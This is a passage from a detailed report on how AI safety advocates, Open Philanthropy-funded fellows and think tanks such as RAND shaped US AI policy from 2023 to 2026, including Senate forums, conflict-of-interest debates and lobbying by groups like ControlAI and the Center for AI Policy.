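Bengio made a weaker claim in his *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023). He called catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one", and acknowledged that nobody can be very confident about dangers that no laboratory has reproduced. He proposed rules similar to drug regulation, under which a developer would have to demonstrate safety before fully training and deploying a dangerous system, and the regulator would have an off-switch. Because he worried as much about who would control a safe system as about an unsafe one, he also proposed several publicly funded nonprofit laboratories in different democracies, so that no single system could dominate.

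Other guests doubted that doomsday was worth the time. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that published her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), told Miller that she rated the risk about as high as other unproven dangers, such as the possibility that a particle accelerator might create a black hole. Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society (2023), said the best protection against future risks was to deal with the ways AI was already harming Americans.

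Russell noticed that the guests who put their p(doom) at zero were almost exactly those with money at stake. His point is fair, but it applies to the other side too. An AI company that warns of catastrophe may also profit if it can afford to follow the resulting rules and its smaller rivals can't. Someone at the forum raised this suspicion of regulatory capture, but several guests said the group quickly dismissed it.

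Schumer had asked for a sober discussion in his *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), and afterwards told reporters that the panellists had been calmer than many AI experts were in public (Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*). In his *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he announced an agreement broad enough for nearly everyone present, that unchecked AI posed "both immediate and long-term risks". Rounds said it was now up to the committees to say what they wanted to take up. The safety advocates got a two-hour session with the Senate leadership, but no commitment to a law.

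### New groups, and a dismissal at OpenAI

While the forums were under way, several policy groups set up in Washington. In October, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that most of them had links to EA.

- The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which the entrepreneur Daniel Colson launched in August, published polls and research that the press picked up. It said that it had already met two dozen lawmakers and would soon start formal lobbying. Anonymous donors from technology and finance provided its first money.
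- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy began to publish research in late September on reducing the risks of frontier AI. Its money came from Rethink Priorities, an EA-linked think tank to which Open Philanthropy had given $2.7 million the year before to study AI governance.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation planned, according to a job advertisement, to become one of the major players in AI policy. Eric Gastfriend, a co-founder who also ran a telehealth company, told Matsakis that he was paying for all of it himself.

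The Center for AI Safety, already known for its extinction statement, registered its first federal lobbyist at about the same time. These groups were small, but their main business in Washington was to press Congress about advanced AI. The cause had lacked such organisations even in Bankman-Fried's day.

On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, whose testimony had done much to make AI risk respectable in the Senate. He returned within days. According to VentureBeat, all the board members who did not work for the company, including Helen Toner of CSET, had EA connections. The affair put the movement in headlines around the world.

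The affair gave critics something other than FTX to point to, but there is little sign that it reduced safety advocates' access that year. Schumer held the doomsday forum 19 days later, with an OpenAI scientist among the guests. When VentureBeat asked technology and policy people about EA in January 2024, some were deeply concerned about its billionaire funding, while others were content to work alongside the movement. Many people in those circles had no firm opinion of EA. One specialist, who led AI research at a cybersecurity training institute, had heard of it but seemed to take it for an AI ethics organisation.

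### Why Washington listened

The release of ChatGPT best fits the timing. Senator Josh Hawley remarked in May that the subcommittee could not have held its hearing a year earlier, because the technology had not yet come to wide public attention. Schumer acknowledged that Congress lacked technical knowledge and said he would rely on outsiders for it, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The San Juan Daily Star. Regret over social media also played a part. Blumenthal told the hearing that Congress had failed to act on it in time and must not repeat the mistake with AI.

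Alarm over ChatGPT explains why Congress wanted advice on AI in 2023, but not why one of the nine forums dealt with doomsday. The demand for expertise helped everyone who had something to say about AI. Banks, film studios and civil rights groups all had seats at the forums, and labour unions supplied 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven. Senators alarmed by ChatGPT could have asked only about jobs, forged images and copyright, as most did in May.

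AI safety regained a hearing largely because of the scientists and company chiefs who backed it. Before the spring of 2023, politicians could easily treat extinction as a fear of internet philosophers. By June, the heads of three leading AI companies and two of the field's most honoured researchers had signed a statement warning of it. Tegmark cited those signatures to senators in October, and Schumer recalled the pause letter when he opened the December forum. After one of the October forums, Schumer told reporters that some guests weren't very worried about the danger and others disagreed, then added, "When it's that severe, we can't take the risk." He could hardly judge the technical dispute himself, so he was weighing the authority of the people in front of him.

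The order of events supports this account, since both open letters came out before 21 June, when Schumer announced his forums and listed doomsday scenarios among their topics. But it doesn't explain why so many eminent people spoke up within ten weeks of one another. According to Hendrycks, many of them had been worried for some time. ChatGPT and GPT-4 made people more willing to listen to them, and two nonprofits provided the letters they signed. Not every eminent figure agreed, and that October LeCun called the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous".

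Open Philanthropy, whose money had no connection with FTX, helped fund the nonprofits behind both open letters. It funded the Center for AI Safety and, according to Matsakis, part of the Future of Life Institute's work. In October 2023 Matsakis put the grantmaker's total spending on AI risks at more than $330 million. That was about $70 million more than a year earlier, if both totals count the same kind of grant, so it kept giving in the year when EA's reputation was at its lowest. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, described the money for AI policy staff as "overwhelmingly lopsided". He said many technologists disagreed with the safety advocates but had no funding or organisations to make their case.

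The money does not explain the timing well, however. Moskovitz and Tuna had been funding work on AI since well before 2022, and no majority leader had asked about p(doom). Their money explains how the cause survived FTX and why it had people ready when Congress called. If Colson and Gastfriend described their funding accurately, the cause had other sources of money too. *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI*, in Gizmodo, relays a later Financial Times argument that well-placed investments in AI companies revived EA. That may be true of later years, but it does not fit 2023, when Moskovitz's money came from Facebook.

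Open Philanthropy's money had already placed experts in Washington by 2023. The fullest account of them is *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, which Brendan Bordelon wrote for Politico at the end of that year. He found aides funded by Open Philanthropy in all three Senate offices that Schumer had chosen to help him investigate AI. In September, researchers from CSET and the RAND Corporation, both think tanks with Open Philanthropy funding, testified at a Senate hearing on AI-enabled threats, where Mitt Romney said that AI terrified him more than it encouraged him. Samuel Hammond, an economist who sympathises with EA, told Bordelon that its funders had begun building this network nearly ten years earlier, when nobody was paying attention to the subject.

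These people were in place before the demand arrived, which is consistent with their having had influence, but what they did with their position is much harder to establish. Bordelon's sceptical sources, several of them anonymous, said that the network skewed how policymakers talk about AI, but none described an aide who put doomsday on Schumer's list or chose the guests. Mark Beall, who had led AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that officials were tracking AI risks long before effective altruists arrived and that it was wrong to believe they were being duped. His old department's record lends his account some credibility, though he was also defending his own work.

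Some members of Congress questioned the funded experts' priorities. Representative Ted Lieu, an influential voice on AI, wondered why tech-funded groups so seldom asked him to do anything about biased facial recognition. Bankman-Fried's super PAC had backed Valerie Foushee, but in October, as the senior Democrat on a House science subcommittee, she called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction".

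Dropping the EA label is the least convincing explanation for the groups' recovery. The new groups began work between August and October, after Altman had testified, the extinction statement had come out and Schumer had announced his forums. Their founders did have good reason to avoid the label, since Bankman-Fried was on trial for fraud that October. Colson, who had once co-directed a project to start an EA group at every college, was distancing himself from the movement by 2023. Gastfriend had co-founded the EA group at Harvard, but the name of his new organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation, doesn't refer to EA. Avoiding the label did not hide these ties for long. Matsakis published both founders' EA histories within three months of the launch of Colson's institute, and nobody in Congress is on record as having turned either of them away because of their past in EA.

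## How do funded fellows and think tanks influence policy?

In 2023, Open Philanthropy funded aides in the offices of Schumer's three Senate partners through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. This Washington nonprofit trains specialists in AI and biotechnology, then pays them while they work in government offices and think tanks. Fellows and think-tank researchers can affect policy because few people in Congress or the agencies understand AI, so officials rely on whoever can explain it to them or write the first draft of a bill or order.

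### How Horizon recruits, trains and places fellows

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, helped launch CSET, the Georgetown think tank, and recruited staff for it. In a November 2023 interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, he recalled that people with technical knowledge had few ways into policy work. Think tanks found it safer to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to try out a fellowship and in 2022 set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit and spent $2.66 million in its first year.

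Horizon offers three levels of fellowship. Applicants need some expertise in a technology but no policy experience. Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, posted on Binghamton University's careers site as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), lists engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors among past fellows. Candidates answer written questions, do interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test.

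| Level | Typical experience | Base salary | First term | Where they may work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months | Think tanks only |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months | Congress, executive branch or think tanks |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more, with leadership experience | $190,000 or more | 12 months | Congress, executive branch or think tanks |

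Every fellow also gets a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits. Pay has risen since 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he wanted salaries high enough not to put people off, but not so high that they attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

Training takes about ten weeks, part-time and mostly online. Fellows learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting dozens of people who work on technology policy. They then look for a host, deciding which offices to approach while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and prepares them for interviews. The host must also want the fellow, so Horizon can't place someone with a senator on its own. Once both sides agree, Horizon starts paying the salary, and the host directs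 and supervises the work. A fellow can stay for up to two years and may spend the first at a think tank and the second in Congress.

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico's October 2023 investigation, reports that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits like Horizon pay people who work in Congress and the executive branch. A fellow can do much of what a regular aide does, within the ethics rules on sponsors. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would be "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues".

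Offices accept fellows because they get a specialist for free. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment written for donors, says less than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government and attributes this to slow hiring and low pay. Horizon ultimately aims to place its fellows in permanent jobs, and by its own count over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy or government. Those the government hires receive public salaries, so the rules on outside pay no longer apply to them, although they owe their start to Horizon's donors.

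### What the fellows have done

Politico found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows across Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. They worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, both important to any AI bill. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was preparing a plan to license AI developers, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Photographs from the closed Senate forum of September 2023 show at least two Horizon fellows, from the offices of Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich.

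This shows that fellows were close to the negotiations, but not that they changed any provision. The offices mostly described the fellows' roles as modest. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, and Todd Young's office said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow, whom the committee later hired, had worked mainly on policy under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not respond. Politicians have reason to play down the help they get from donor-funded staff, so these accounts are weak evidence of how much influence the fellows had.

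Victoria Houed was a fellow in the office of the Speaker of the House through TechCongress, a nonprofit that has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices. She worked on a broadband bill and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. She told Roll Call (*Trading startups for statutes*, 2026) that committee seats, leadership posts and length of service counted for more in Congress than good ideas. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy told Schneider in *Doing Big Things in Policy* that just learning how to get something into the annual defence bill takes time. A fellow on a one-year term can therefore write good text and still depend on senior aides to get it into law.

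The clearest examples of fellows working on a cause that many effective altruists support are two who worked on export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found both in Horizon's own profiles. One did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, studied whether such controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government.

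The newspaper's best-known example is weaker evidence of influence. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. The Senate added it to its version of the defence bill. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the legislation. The fellow may have, but national security hawks with no interest in EA also wanted tighter controls on chips for China, so Banks had his own reasons for introducing the act.

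### More fellows and more donors

The Horizon Institute for Public Service's fellowship programme has grown steadily. By early 2026 more than 80 fellows had taken full-time placements since 2022, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. By July Horizon described a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. It has continued to place people under a Republican administration that has attacked EA. A notice Horizon circulated through Rutgers University in 2026 lists the White House and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) among its placements. That year Horizon also ran an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to get experienced people into executive branch offices as soon as possible.

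The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Think tanks that have hosted fellows range from Brookings to the conservative Heritage Foundation. This spread makes it hard to call the fellowship partisan, though it also gives AI safety advocates contacts whichever party controls Congress.

Horizon's funders are harder to identify than its fellows. Tax filings record $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The largest was Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which gave $11.8 million in 2023, or 39% of the total. Another $14 million came from the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which individuals recommend grants, and the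 filings name only the manager. Moskovitz and Tuna's share could therefore be higher than 39%, though Horizon certainly has other donors. Horizon held $20 million in assets in 2024, 68% more than a year earlier, according to Grantable, so losing one funder would threaten it less than it would have threatened the first cohort.

### RAND and the executive order of October 2023

Think tanks supply the arguments and proposals that fellows and other aides use. They publish research, brief staff, testify and sometimes draft text for officials. They also employ people between government jobs. RAND, one of the country's oldest think tanks, did all of this on AI in 2023.

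Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House before becoming RAND's chief executive. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Matheny could spend both grants at his discretion. That September he became one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. RAND said it had reviewed the position for conflicts and called him a "financially disinterested trustee".

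Policy proposals can circulate among congressional staff before they are published. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND information scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of a network of policy groups set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. In the email, which Politico obtained, he wrote that he had already shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted privacy because the plan was unfinished. Matheny later recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post.

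Congress did not pass a licensing law, but Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October 2023, required developers of powerful models to report to the government. Donald Trump revoked it when he returned to office.

The strongest evidence of RAND's role in the order comes from RAND itself. Matheny told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a major White House action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday acknowledged that RAND personnel had helped draft the order, according to CryptoRank's summary of later Politico reporting.

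How much RAND drafted is in dispute. A hostile letter to RAND on the Senate Commerce Committee's website complains that RAND's spokesman tried to play down its help as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter cites Politico's finding that RAND's senior information scientist and others supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4, on safety and security. Neither the letter nor these press summaries reproduces the drafts, so an outside reader can't compare them with the final order.

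The letter also notes that the order contains all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress in 2023. This overlap supports the claim that RAND shaped the order but doesn't prove it on its own. Matheny and Alstott had recently worked in the same White House, so some of the ideas may have started there, and other specialists were recommending similar measures. RAND's admission that it helped is better evidence than the overlap.

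An AI researcher told Politico, in remarks quoted by the conservative site Liberty Nation, that helping an administration carry out its own priorities is different from being the "initial recommender for key provisions". The researcher thought the second role had turned RAND from a technical adviser into an "influence operation". Hiday replied that RAND exists to research important questions and share its findings, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). Officials do ask think tanks for draft language, and they don't have to use it. But the public did not know who had written the drafts when Biden signed the order.

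The evidence doesn't establish that Open Philanthropy bought those provisions. The grants arrived five or six months before the order and supported work on the same subject, but nothing in these accounts shows the funder asking for a provision. RAND says that strict guidelines keep donors from influencing its conclusions. Still, Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) described a wave of concern inside RAND, and one employee warned at the October meeting that the connection could damage its reputation for rigour and objectivity.

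A donor may not need to give researchers instructions to influence policy. Matheny was worried about AI long before he ran RAND, and Open Philanthropy had already funded CSET under his leadership. In 2020 it gave the Center for a New American Security a grant specifically for the work of Paul Scharre, who later advocated licensing for advanced AI. Such grants can affect policy without changing any researcher's opinion, because they determine which opinions have full-time staff supporting them.

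### The charge of conflict of interest

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, which had earlier examined the disclosure rules for fellows, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest, or draft bills or brief members on subjects that could benefit those funders. He described Horizon's fellows as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made a similar complaint about the executive branch. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, he argued in letters to federal agencies that AI fellows paid by outside groups might be serving their funders rather than the public, and he named Moskovitz. Cruz had also acknowledged the shortage of expertise, saying that Congress "doesn't know what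 the hell it's doing" on AI.

Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. He promised to put any returns back into his philanthropy. That removes the motive of personal enrichment but leaves an institutional one, since a more valuable Anthropic would mean more money for the causes he supports. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board in 2023. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company and that the 2017 grant to OpenAI had bought no shares.

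Stretton's description still overstates the case. Open Philanthropy was a grantmaker with ties to AI companies, and it wanted rules that some of those companies disliked. In June 2023 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing, the policy that critics thought would benefit his employer. The stronger complaint is that the donors have their own aims for AI policy, whether or not they own shares. The House rule against benefiting a sponsor treats Horizon, rather than its donors, as the sponsor.

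Horizon responds that it has no policy goals. Zwetsloot said that Horizon does not screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risk or direct them to particular offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it turns down money from donors who want to use the fellowship to get particular policies adopted. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even when it was paying them directly.

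In August 2022 Open Philanthropy stated that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It said in the same document that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon's later description dropped the passage. The statement shows that the funder hoped to attract people who shared its concerns, though it was not a test of belief.

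Recruitment can tilt the fellowship towards people who worry about AI, even if Horizon doesn't screen applicants for ideology. The opportunities board on EA's website listed the 2026 Horizon Fellowship under global catastrophic risks, and people who read that board are more likely than most to worry about AI. Horizon also recruits through university careers offices. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. Horizon's claim that it doesn't screen for ideology is therefore believable, but its fellows' views may still differ from those of AI specialists in general.

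David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suggested full disclosure of where fellows come from. He compared Horizon to a hypothetical foundation, indirectly backed by the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, that paid for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. With disclosure, Congress could keep the experts, and a senator reading a fellow's memo on licensing would know that the fellow's salary came originally from a donor worried about catastrophic AI.

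### Other sponsors of technology fellows

Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that Horizon is one of several groups that pay for technology fellows, and named TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society whose congressional AI fellows have had support from technology companies. TechCongress placed 15 people in Congress in 2026, who work on subjects including AI and export controls, according to its *Where They're Serving*.

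The AAAS programme raises a more direct conflict of interest than Horizon does. The technology companies that fund it can gain or lose money when Congress writes an AI law, whereas Horizon's main known donors have promised to give away what they earn from AI. Both programmes place a nonprofit between the donor and the fellow, and both give congressional offices free expertise. The objection that Horizon's backers have ties to AI companies applies at least as strongly when the companies themselves pay. Concern about donors' ideology applies more to Horizon, because a company that wants to sell its products has no comparable cause to promote.

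The practice is also older than Horizon. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, reports that Schmidt Futures, former Google chief Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, indirectly paid staff in Biden's White House science office while Schmidt was investing heavily in AI companies. Companies can also lobby officials directly, and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a comment on the Politico investigation. Horizon's first-year budget was less than a twentieth of that, though a dollar spent on an aide inside a Senate office may buy more influence than one spent on a lobbyist who has to ask for a meeting.

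### Do distant risks crowd out present ones?

Other critics worried more about what Washington would neglect than about who paid the fellows. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who attended one of Schumer's forums, told Politico that the concern with speculative harms was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared that lawmakers would overlook bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also expected licensing to favour the few companies able to afford it, which critics call regulatory capture.

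Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that Congress has little time for technology and that people in the field feel they get "one shot" before it loses interest. If a well-funded network persuades members to use that chance on the risk of human extinction from AI, they may never address problems such as biased hiring tools.

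RAND's Hiday replied that analysts can and should study catastrophic risks alongside other risks. CSET said that some of its researchers emphasise the harms of existing AI, and Levine said that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees don't share its worries about catastrophe. Zwetsloot gave examples of Horizon fellows, including one who audited AI tools for equity and another who helped run the government's free Covid-19 test programme. These examples show that Horizon also funds work unrelated to extinction. They don't address Venkatasubramanian's point about Congress, whose members have less time than think tanks do to consider many risks at once.

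The events of 2023 give his argument only limited support, because Schumer's forums and the May hearing dealt mostly with nearer-term problems. A critic would need to identify a bill on bias or privacy that lost staff time or votes to work on long-term risk to show crowding out, and neither Raji nor Venkatasubramanian named one to Politico. Congress had also failed to pass a general privacy law for years before Horizon existed.

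The two have a stronger case about unequal resources. In late September 2023, Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held a briefing on AI and civil rights at the Capitol, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought this loose alliance could not compete with Open Philanthropy's network. "They're so organized, they're so homogenous in their ideology," she said.

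## How do advocates brief and lobby members of Congress?

Advocates without a fellow in a congressional office have to ask for a meeting. They usually meet first with an aide who covers AI along with many other subjects, and have perhaps half an hour to explain why a technology the aide uses every day might be dangerous.

### A briefing from start to finish

The most detailed account of such meetings comes from Britain. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people), began briefing members of the UK's legislatures in the autumn of 2024. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes more than 150 meetings up to February 2026. Of these, 140 were introductory, and in 126 of those she spoke to the parliamentarian in person. American advocates rely much more on meetings with staff.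 The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that closed in 2025, counted 406 meetings with congressional staffers in two years. ControlAI's experience is therefore more useful for learning how to explain AI to a politician than for learning how to get a meeting with a member of Congress.

American volunteers already use ControlAI's material. In April 2026 Torres published a kit for meetings with congressional offices, using material from ControlAI and from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI. The kit mistakenly describes ControlAI's 140 British briefings as congressional briefings.

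ControlAI knew nobody in Parliament when it started, so it wrote to as many members as it could. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win because they had no colleagues to follow. Once 40 or 50 had signed up, they began introducing other members, and emails from constituents made more members willing to meet. In the United States, ControlAI says it has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to their elected officials. A group with more money can hire people whom congressional offices already know. In the summer of 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported two lobbyists: a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and a former chief economist of the Senate homeland security committee.

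The first conversation with an aide is often basic. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, estimated that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. In a passage that García Martínez quotes, Green-Lowe recalled meeting at least five offices in December 2024 that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. One House member did not know that people cannot just read how a language model reaches its answers. The director of a district office asked for help explaining what a data centre is. Torres's *Cheat Sheet*, a card for volunteers to keep in front of them, recommends trying new arguments on staffers because they are candid about what works.

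Volunteers leave behind a handout, *AI Safety Briefing*. It defines superintelligence, cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the chance of a civilisational catastrophe is 10–25%, and reprints the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. These expert opinions are the most persuasive part, since an aide can't check the technical claims in half an hour and has no reason to take a volunteer's word for them. The handout also cites a Gallup survey in which 97% of Americans agreed that AI needs rules. This is less useful to a member, because people who agree on the need for rules may want very different ones, and the survey result doesn't show how many voters would support a ban.

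Some groups demonstrate the risks of AI directly. The Center for AI Policy invited AI safety teams from across the country to show these risks to congressional staffers and Representative Bill Foster. Foster spoke at the event and has since attended others on AI safety.

After the explanation, advocates make a request. One British parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to complain, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now mentions possible next steps earlier. ControlAI first asked British members to support a public statement that cites expert warnings of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Signing is a small commitment, but it puts a member's concern on record and gives ControlAI a name to show the next member. Once members knew the subject better, ControlAI began discussing a prohibition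 with them.

García Martínez sees follow-up as a matter of personal relations. When an MP offered to fetch coffee before a short meeting that was already late, she declined, but her colleague accepted. He explained afterwards that visitors who rush through their talking points and leave look like salespeople. Her account is mostly about first meetings, though, since just over ten of the 150 meetings were follow-ups.

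ControlAI measures its success by public commitments. More than 100 UK parliamentarians had backed its statement by February 2026, and superintelligence came up in two House of Lords debates that January. In March, 11 MPs from three parties sponsored an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI models or data centres in an emergency. The House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment when *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the EA Forum, described it. García Martínez credits some of the change to deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress, which would have worried politicians even without ControlAI's outreach.

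ControlAI reports giving more than 100 briefings in Washington since mid-2025, but it counts members of Congress and their staff together, so the figure doesn't show how many lawmakers it briefed.

Williams (2025), in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, gives a more specific account of the Center for AI Policy, where he wrote reports. Congressional offices accepted the center's edits to three draft bills, including one change that expanded a safety office's powers. The center endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican whom it had endorsed, later questioned the heads of AI companies in language similar to the center's own. The edits are the best evidence of influence because they changed the text of draft bills, but Williams admits that "we don't really know" what effect the center had.

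### The main groups and their methods

The groups that lobby for AI safety differ in what they ask for and in whom they send to ask.

- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants to be the place where Congress goes for advice on any AI question, so it works on present harms as well as catastrophic ones. Williams thought it had the biggest team in the field in 2025. Its president is Brad Carson, a former congressman, according to Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*.
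- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund treats AI as a matter of national security and has concentrated on chips. It supports ways to verify where exported chips end up and more capacity for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls. In 2024 it sent congressional offices 15 proposals for AI safety measures to add to defence and general funding bills, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*.
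- Encode spreads its effort over events, state bills, executive policy and the annual defence bill, and has more of a grassroots character than the other two.
- ControlAI briefs lawmakers itself and gives the public tools to write to them. It asks for a global ban on superintelligence and rejects moratoriums on data centres, which it says do not deal with the risk of extinction.
- PauseAI US has more than 15 local groups that train people to contact and visit their representatives. By 2025 it had held over 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers, and it wants a treaty banning superintelligence until people know how to control it.
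- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sends its own experts. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took his case for a registry of advanced chips to the Senate in 2023, and *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* lists him among the witnesses at later hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

Groups with narrower goals also lobby as a coalition. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits and a federal law that would leave states free to go further. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed, as did Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, which are not EA organisations. Public Citizen had been part of the alliance on AI and civil rights that Deborah Raji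 thought could not compete with Open Philanthropy's network in 2023, but in 2026 it signed the same letter as some of that network's members.

### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy asked Congress for more than most of these groups did. Its model bill would have required licences and independent audits for advanced AI, made liability stricter and given the government emergency powers. It knew this was ambitious, so it also drafted smaller bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning for frontier AI. According to Legis1, which tracks lobbying disclosures, Green-Lowe was one of its three lobbyists. The others were a man with more than 16 years' experience in the House and a former technology adviser to Representative Anna Eshoo.

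In the spring of 2025, Green-Lowe told EA Forum readers that the usual donors had declined to keep funding the center. He said it would close unless it found money within 30 days, and it has since closed.

Green-Lowe argued in a series of posts that funders were wrong to prioritize research over advocacy. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He thought the main problem was that AI developers have private incentives to take risks, and that only Congress was strong enough to override those incentives with lasting rules. In his view, research could help only if someone took its proposals to the people who write laws.

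Williams's best guess was that about $20 million of the $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5%, went to direct advocacy. He was 90% confident that the share was between 1% and 15%. He also counted more than ten fellowships that trained AI safety researchers and none that trained advocates, and found that major funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts.

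Funders were cautious because clumsy advocacy can make AI safety a partisan cause or leave the country with a bad law, whereas failed research usually wastes only money. Congress rarely repeals laws. Some funders also feared that a weak group would take up time that a congressional office might have given to a better one. Several people familiar with the funding told Williams that the center's own mistakes had mattered most. It had hired too quickly and lacked technical expertise, and two members of its founding team had left early. Tax law was also an obstacle, because many foundations and donor-advised funds can't give to a 501(c)(4).

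A reader who commented on Williams's article suspected another motive, because Moskovitz and Karnofsky had ties to Anthropic and stood to gain from the success of a company that advocates might want to restrain. Williams doubted that profit played a role. He thought some funders saw less need to lobby because they trusted AI companies more to behave responsibly.

Funders did support advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker close to the rationalists, had funded the Center for AI Policy more than once. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, had made large grants to ARI and its charitable arm, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*. ARI had a broader agenda and more experienced staff than the center. Green-Lowe's complaint is more convincing as a claim about how ambitious the advocacy was. When his center closed, Williams knew of no other advocacy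 group that was drafting a law strong enough to reduce the risk substantially. ControlAI arrived in Washington at about that time and spoke just as openly about extinction, but it asked for a ban rather than a licensing system.

### The industry's campaign of 2024

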